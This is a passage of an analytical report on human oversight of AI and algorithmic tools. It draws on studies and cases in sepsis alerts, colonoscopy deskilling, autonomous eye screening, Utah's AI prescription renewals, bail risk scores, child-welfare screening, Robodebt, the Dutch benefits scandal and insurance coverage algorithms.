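Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. The company says 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the original. The new version did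 better at every site and every threshold, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

The results also show why each hospital has to run its own test of the model. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more patients. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition during that gap, and the researchers excluded them. With those cases included, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases in advance instead of 60%.

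The false alert rate depends on how alerts are counted. The percentages above count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient had 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues counted each high score separately, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 24 false alerts for every true one, and warns that clinicians may stop paying attention. The per-patient count applies to a team that reviews a daily list of high-risk patients, and the per-score count applies to a nurse who gets an alert for every high score.

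When most alerts are false, human oversight is hard to perform and hard to check. If 24 of 25 alerts are false and each takes three minutes to investigate, a nurse spends 75 minutes to find one case. A nurse who dismisses every alert without looking is right 96% of the time, and the resulting log looks much like a careful nurse's. The two logs differ only on the true alerts, which are about four in every 100. The hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours to reduce interruptions, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

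The sepsis model also shows how a tool can distort its own evaluation. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct. An alert can also look wrong if it leads to early treatment that prevents the organ damage that would have confirmed the diagnosis. The distortion was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. But the researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, so a more accurate model may still not have helped patients.

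Hospitals can monitor most of what this study measured, including local sensitivity, the number of alerts, how far alerts precede a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, and differences between groups of patients. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. Many hospitals don't run these checks. In a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed, 61% of American hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

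### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors who use this software become worse at finding adenomas without it.

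Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the examination date determined whether it was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

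The comparison was not randomised, and the centres' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience would lose skill in three months. The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

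The examinations done with AI provide another reason for doubt, because their detection rate of 25.3% was also below the unaided rate before the software was introduced. If doctors had lost only unaided skill, AI should have made up at least some of the loss, and it may have. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered both rates, and these data can't distinguish between the explanations. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

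If the decline was real, it would also affect how we read earlier trials. Within the later period, AI seemed to raise detection by about 3 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the doctors had AI. Wang and Baiocchi warn of this distortion in trials where the same doctors work both with and without AI.

A larger Norwegian study did not find deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

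| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding such a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a lasting effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The less experienced doctors showed no clear lasting gain or loss after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the result for this group is less certain.

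Both studies may be right. In Poland, doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, and they may have searched less actively on the days without it. In Norway, doctors lost the software permanently, so they had time to return to their old habits. Pedersen and colleagues favour this explanation. Losing the software may also have had little effect on the experienced Norwegian doctors, because it had not helped them and they may hardly have relied on it. A measure limited to polyps of 5 mm or more could also miss a decline in finding smaller ones.

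*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling, the Polish one. For beginners, some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later got better results. The group was very small, but the result suggests that the same software could help a trainee learn where to look and make an expert look less carefully.

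A hospital can't detect deskilling if every examination uses AI. The Polish centres could measure it because they did not use AI on some days, and other hospitals could do the same. Local data can also lead a hospital to drop a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) reports that Stanford's outpatient unit tried polyp detection software for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without. The unit did not keep the software.

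### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, but many patients never have the regular eye examinations that would catch the damage in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any medical specialty to make a diagnostic assessment without a doctor reviewing the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) reports that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 patients. The maker now reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. A competitor, EyeArt, followed in 2020.

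A medical assistant photographs the patient's eyes at an ordinary clinic, and the software reports whether they show disease that needs a specialist. Patients with a positive result go to an eye doctor, and those with a negative result return for another screening the next year.

Several limits on the software's use take the place of a doctor's review. It looks for one disease, uses specified cameras, and decides only whether to refer the patient. A specialist examines everyone with a positive result before treatment, so people catch the false alarms. But nobody routinely checks the negative results, and a patient with missed disease may wait a year for the next screening. Repeat screening helps less if the software misses the same damage twice for the same reason.

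The software also depends on the quality of the photographs. Hanhart and colleagues report that it could not grade 12–43% of images from cameras used without pupil-widening drops, compared with 3.4% when patients had the drops. At those rates, a clinic that took one photograph of each of 1,000 patients and referred everyone whose photograph was ungradable would refer 120–430 patients for that reason without the drops, and 34 with them.

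| | 12% ungradable | 43% ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| Referred because of the photograph | 120 | 430 |
| Referred correctly by the software | 77 | 50 |
| Referred wrongly by the software | 74 | 48 |
| Total referred | 271 | 528 |
| Disease missed | 11 | 7 |

At the higher rate, more than half the patients still need a specialist, which defeats much of the purpose in an area with few specialists. The clinic could fix this with eye drops or a better camera, but only if it tracks the rate.

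Real-world programmes have come close to the trial's accuracy. A national programme in Thailand recorded a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% over 7,651 examinations. In a randomised trial, autonomous screening led more young people with diabetes to see an eye specialist than ordinary referral did. The evidence on accuracy and access is therefore fairly good, but most evaluations have not measured whether patients keep their sight.

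The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors. This suits a system whose users can't check its answer, and it avoids making the clinic a moral crumple zone. Hanhart and colleagues note that most AI vendors instead disclaim liability and leave it with physicians.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a similar arrangement for a decision with less settled rules. An AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, asks patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew the prescription. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

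The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an AI system to renew prescriptions only for drugs on a fixed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. Before discussing a request, it must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often the physicians who reviewed them agreed.

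According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician in the pilot must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can prescribe by itself, with random checks on about 10% of renewals.

These numbers are enough to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. If the system then makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, a random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all of them. A check after the prescription has gone out may also come too late for that patient. If reviewing physicians see the AI's decision first, their agreement may partly reflect automation bias, so it would be better for them to decide before seeing it.

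The main evidence in Doctronic's proposal is a comparison of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, which tested the diagnosis of new complaints. That is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug they already take.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, it is fairer to compare the system with that practice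 than with a full reassessment, but the state needs data on both. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, without which the system depends more on what patients remember to mention.

About three months after launch, the state published a status report on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the disagreements between its system and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team found vulnerabilities when it deliberately attacked the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request at that stage, so the safety record can't show how safe the AI would be alone.

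The pilot has since become one of several. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that four companies had pilots in the state and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

The agreement is clearer about liability than about supervision. It preserves patients' right to sue the company and protects clinicians from professional discipline if they were only the named prescriber for a renewal. That is fair to a clinician who made no decision, but a patient who sees a doctor's name on a prescription could reasonably think the doctor had considered it. The state and the company therefore have to provide the oversight that the doctor's name implies.

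### Recalls, incident reports and drafted notes

Regulators learn about many failures from incident reports and recalls. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branda Lee and colleagues examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before release missed problems that soon appeared in use.

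These figures can't show how often AI harms patients. Someone has to notice a failure and connect it to the software before they can report it, and a missed bleed, unlike a software crash, often isn't obvious. A device with many reports may have more users or more careful users.

Note-writing software is even harder to monitor, and in the United States it is generally not regulated as a medical device. It records a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note, which the clinician must correct and sign. In a 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues gave 238 physicians one of two such tools or neither. Physicians who used the tools reported that drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event.

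Physicians can report only the errors they notice. Suppose 10 of 100 AI-drafted notes contain an important error, and physicians correct seven and report two. The hospital learns of two errors, while three remain in signed notes and may mislead the next doctor. The share of drafts that physicians edit is also ambiguous, because it falls both when the software improves and when physicians stop reading the drafts. A hospital would learn more by having a second clinician compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, with patients' consent, which is also the surest way to find omissions.

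### Who can notice each failure

In all these cases, the person dealing with the patient can catch only some of the errors. The table shows who could detect and correct the rest.

| Tool | What people can catch case by case | What takes pooled records | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | A false alarm about one patient | A badly chosen threshold | The hospital's software team, Epic |
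| Polyp detection | A false mark on the video | A fall in unaided detection | The head of the endoscopy unit |
| Eye screening | A false positive, at the specialist's examination | Missed disease, too many ungradable photographs | The clinic, the maker |
| Utah renewals | An unsuitable renewal, while clinicians authorise each one | Rare harms after that stage | The company, the state |
| Drafted notes | An error the clinician notices | Errors left in signed notes | The hospital, the vendor |

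Case-by-case review is most useful where a clinician has information that the software lacks and enough time to use it. The failures in the third column need systemic oversight by someone with data on many patients and the authority to change or stop the tool. A large hospital can do much of this itself, but a small eye-screening clinic has too few cases. The software's maker or a regulator would have to combine results from many such clinics, including later diagnoses among patients the software had cleared.

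## Risk scores and automated decisions in courts, welfare and insurance

A hospital's interests mostly coincide with the patient's, since a hospital that misses a bleed has failed at its own job, but insurers, benefits agencies and courts may have interests that conflict with those of the people they make decisions about. An insurer saves money when it stops paying for a nursing home a week early, and a benefits agency can report wrongly reclaimed money as savings. Judges have no financial stake in detaining a defendant, but many American judges face elections, and voters hear far more about defendants who commit crimes on bail than about detained defendants who would have stayed out of trouble if released.

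### Judges who returned to their old habits

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial or must first put up money (money bail). Kentucky judges have long had a risk score to help them decide. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 2011 version, which has 12 questions. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse adds two. A total of 0 to 5 means low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. In June 2011 a state law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases.

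The economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect, then drifted back towards their earlier habits. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that Virginia judges also relied on a sentencing tool at first, then used it less.

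A randomised trial in Utah found a larger effect, but judges there still rejected most recommendations to release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges in four counties made the first bail decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Where the tool favoured release without bail, judges demanded cash in about 80% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and about 72% when they could. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider, mostly American research and concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges seem to respond to these tools more like the officers in the Kenyan clinics, who ignored good alerts, than like the doctors who followed planted errors in experiments.

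Kentucky judges already had defendants' risk levels before June 2011, when the state's law added a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off for high risk. The likely explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

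That protection did not help all defendants equally. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The two groups had received similar treatment before the law took effect. Most of the new gap came from differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A defendant who compared his case with others before the same judge might therefore find nothing wrong, even though outcomes across the state had become less equal.

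### Whether the overrides are any good

Judges could be right to reject the scores, which are not very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. Between a defendant who later missed court or was rearrested and one who did neither, the tools ranked the first as riskier 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge who knows something useful about the case has plenty of room to improve on that.

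In the American city studied in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm that advised them on pretrial release, and most of those judges made overrides no better than random ones. According to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The rate of pretrial misconduct among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than among the people the algorithm would have chosen at the same release rate.

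The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. In a survey, they put more weight on factors outside the score, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges seemed to put more weight on demographic factors, including race, and were influenced by unrelated cases. After they dealt with someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. An average override rate would not show this difference between judges, so a court would need to compare each judge's overrides with what happened to the defendants.

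Public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges better at using risk scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Interviews in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) suggest that judges in four large courts also cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

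Overrides looked more useful in Georgia, where parole officers can change the level of supervision that a score recommends. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, used the random assignment of officers to compare parolees near the cut-offs between levels. Stricter supervision than the tool recommended reduced rearrests, while lighter supervision had no clear effect. This is limited support for officers' judgement, because closer supervision might have reduced rearrests among whichever parolees they picked. About 65% of the parolees officers moved to a stricter level were Black, compared with 57% of those they kept at the recommended level.

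Courts also have to ask whether the score measures the right thing, because it estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested without cash bail, not how much bail would change that likelihood. Imai and colleagues point out that some people would be rearrested with or without bail, and that bail could make others more likely to be rearrested, perhaps because a few weeks in jail made them lose a job. A judge who imposes bail because of a high score therefore doesn't know whether bail will make rearrest less likely.

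### Call screeners who caught a faulty score

The best evidence for human oversight outside medicine comes from an accident involving a risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect leads to an investigation. The tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, used public records to score each family from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, it marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

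The county later discovered that the software had been feeding wrong values into the model, including zeros for families who did have a history in the records, so some families got the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

Screeners sent 66% of "mandatory" cases for investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. Caseworkers then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests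 that the screeners had noticed real problems.

Screeners caught some errors, but fewer of the ones that hurt parents. More than half the families with a false "mandatory" label still faced an investigation, and below the highest scores, screeners showed no clear tendency to correct a score that was too high. One possible reason is that a child's death after a wrongly dropped case may be reported in the news, while an unnecessary investigation frightens the family but gets no press coverage.

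De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several conditions that helped. Screeners heard the allegation themselves, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, which still showed the correct values. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also displayed only a number, without its inputs. Listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. The researchers could not test these explanations separately. Their results also concern a calculation error, and a screener with access to the right data may still miss a bias in a model that is working as designed.

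Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of Allegheny data and reported in 2022 that decisions by the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. That year the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the racial disparities, and Oregon announced soon afterwards that it would stop using a tool inspired by Allegheny's. In January 2023 the AP reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Every screener hired since 2016 has learned the job with the score on the screen, so the county can't assume that new staff would catch a similar fault.

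### How Robodebt removed the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning at all. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office mostly held annual totals. When the two sets of records disagreed, staff had previously investigated and could ask an employer for payroll details. The new process put that work on the claimant:

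1. A computer compared the tax office's figure with the income the person had reported while on benefits.
2. If they differed, a letter asked the person to confirm or correct the figure, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier.
3. If the person did not reply or could not find payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their pay in every fortnight.
4. The system calculated a debt, often with a 10% recovery fee, and the government or a private debt collector pursued it.

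Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have earned money throughout her unemployment and hidden it. The method is wrong for almost anyone whose income varies, as it does for a large share of people who need benefits for part of a year.

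An official could have spotted the problem in her file within minutes, but at stage 3 nobody was required to check it. A proper review would have been difficult anyway, because the government went from about 20,000 of these checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The formula could be explained, but the early letters didn't explain it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that they also left out the number of the dedicated helpline.

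Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so it dealt with the individual cases and kept sending letters to everyone else. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when a test case was before the Federal Court, and it then conceded that case.

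When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

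### A reviewer with nothing to review

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and an official examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. In the terms of the oversight research, the official had the power to clear a family but lacked the knowledge to do it well. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully processed applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in the model, and later fined it €2.75 million.

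Officials also pursued all the parents who used particular childcare agencies, so not every case came from the model. The repayment demands that followed ruined families. Under an all-or-nothing reading of the law, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could oblige parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called its report of December 2020 *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. The number of parents recognised as victims later passed 40,000.

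Many Dutch parents used their right to appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. An appeal can correct a misapplied rule, but it does little good while judges think the rule requires the unjust result.

### Coverage algorithms in American courts

In the United States, the main insurance dispute is over Medicare Advantage, private health plans that mostly cover people over 65. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may need weeks in a nursing facility, and the plan decides how long to pay. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need this care.

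They allege that the company pressed its staff to keep to the estimates and used them to override doctors. They also allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appeals that patients won. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says the estimates are a guide and that physicians decide under Medicare's rules.

The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it can't be used as the program's error rate. The plaintiffs themselves say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals and two reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 998 were wrongful. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall rate of wrongful denials may be much lower than 90%, though it could still be high.

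In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had done what it said. The judge assumed the allegations were true for the purposes of the ruling and did not find that the program had denied anyone care.

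A case against another insurer, Cigna, concerns the speed of review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna replied that the software is simple sorting technology and that the reviews happen after patients have had their treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the resulting lawsuit proceed, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

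The firmest evidence comes from a US Senate subcommittee rather than from these lawsuits. In October 2024 it reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The timing is suspicious, but the figures don't show how many denials were wrong or how many the software caused.

### Contesting the decision

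Effective oversight needs people with "fitting intentions". These are harder to count on in an insurer's reviewer or a fraud investigator, whose employer may prefer a particular answer, than in a radiologist, who has a professional duty to the patient. Mistakes can also be harder to detect. McKay notes that judges can see a mistake only when they are lenient, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial. In medicine, a specialist's examination often exposes a false positive, but a false debt may look real until somebody produces a payslip.

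Contestability means that a person harmed by a decision can find out about it, challenge it and get it changed. In welfare and insurance, it deserves more weight than a real-time override, because the person harmed has a motive to find the error and usually has evidence that the institution lacks, such as a payslip. It would also have worked against Robodebt's income averaging, which an official with a quota might have approved.

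A right of appeal achieves little by itself. The health policy organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.7% of the denials of advance approval for care in 2023, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed decisions. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 117 appeals and 96 reversals, while nobody re-examined the other 883. A reviewer who caught even a fifth of the errors before the denials were issued might help more people than the appeals did.

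Appeals protect people better when the institution has to act on the faults they uncover. If a tribunal rejects a method of calculation, the agency should have to reopen every case that used it, and the ruling should be public. Under those rules, Robodebt might have ended in 2017. The notice also has to include the figures behind the decision, and the agency should have to prove the debt. Whoever hears the appeal needs the authority to change the result and must review the evidence afresh, because a second official who sees only the same score can do little more than repeat the first decision.

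The agency should also wait for the outcome of an appeal before it collects money or ends a payment. A family that has lost its home over a false debt can't easily get it back. Some people who do owe money will appeal just to gain time, but the agency can still collect from most of them later. For a patient in a nursing facility, even a fast appeal may come too late if the insurer stops paying first and the family can't cover the bill.

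Appeals come too late for some decisions. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay bail of $7,500. A successful appeal in the third month would have spared him very little of that time. A child protection agency also cannot wait for an appeal before it visits a child who may be in danger. In these cases the judge or call screener has to catch the error at the start, and to do that they need the time and independent information that Allegheny's screeners had.

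## What patients and clinicians say they want

Surveys and interviews can show what people expect from medical AI, which uses they would accept, and which requirements designers have overlooked, but not whether a safeguard works. If a patient wants a doctor to check every AI summary, her answer is not evidence of how many mistakes the doctor would catch. Answers also don't reliably predict behaviour. A nurse may honestly tell an interviewer that she would check everything an AI system did, then stop checking after a month in which she found no errors.

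### Telling patients and asking their permission

Most Americans want to know when AI is used in their care. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, weighted to represent the US adult population, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a healthcare provider to tell them (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* describes a national survey from November 2025 that also asked about permission to use AI. About 1,000 people answered those questions, according to Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*.

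| Use of AI | Provider should tell them (Yam and colleagues) | Provider should notify them or ask permission (University of Michigan) | Provider should ask permission each time (University of Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 81% | 86% | 54% |
| Note-taking | 72% | 84% | 46% |
| Scheduling | 56% | 84% | 45% |

(The Michigan questions grouped diagnosis with choosing treatments, note-taking with visit summaries, and scheduling with billing.)

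The surveys nearly agree on diagnosis but differ by 28 points on scheduling. The answer options probably explain much of the gap. Yam and colleagues let people answer yes, no or not sure, while two of the three Michigan options included some form of notice. A hospital can be confident that patients want to be told when AI helps diagnose them, but much less confident that they want to be told when it books their appointments.

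One patient in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* said they wanted to know about AI in device monitoring so they would know whom to contact if something went wrong. A notice that named the tool's purpose and a contact person would help with that, whereas a poster saying "we use AI" would not.

Asking patients for permission to use AI is harder than telling them about it. In focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists favoured telling patients, while physicians worried about overwhelming them and adding to staff workload. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. That comparison is a better argument against asking permission than against telling patients. At two minutes each, asking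 permission for the CT tool's 10,000 scans would take 333 hours a year, and some patients would be unconscious and unable to answer.

Telling patients that AI wrote a message slightly lowers their satisfaction with it. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system to rate replies to invented patient messages. The researchers randomly varied whether AI or a doctor had written the reply, and which of the two was named as its author. On a five-point scale, participants rated replies written by AI 0.30 points higher than those written by doctors, but they rated replies labelled as AI-written 0.13 points lower than those labelled as written by a doctor. Since 78% were satisfied when AI was named as the author, compared with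 82% when a doctor was, a hospital would gain little in patient satisfaction by hiding its use of AI.

Many patients don't know whether AI has been used in their care. In the Pew survey, 16% said a provider had used it, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure. Yet 71% of non-federal US hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. A hospital doesn't use every tool on every patient, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the 37% are probably wrong. Patients also seem to be growing warier. In January 2026, the polling company SSRS found that 42% of 1,007 US adults were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

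### The wish for a doctor's review

In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) surveyed 275 people in Australia, 71% of whom had a degree, about AI-written summaries of medical consultations. They found that 88% would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed a summary before sharing it, and 91% thought clinicians should remain responsible for its accuracy.

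The participants also compared two summaries of the same conversation without knowing who had written them. Most preferred GPT-4's summary to a doctor's (71%) and found it more empathetic (62%). Only 54% correctly identified it as the AI's, which is about what guessing would produce. The comparison used a single pair of short texts, so the result may depend on one doctor's writing style. A pleasant summary can also leave out something important, and readers can't judge this if they don't know what is missing. Among the participants, 76% agreed that AI tools may omit or misrepresent information.

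The question about review didn't include any drawbacks. It would be more informative to ask whether patients would still want the review if it delayed the summary by two days and caught six errors in ten.

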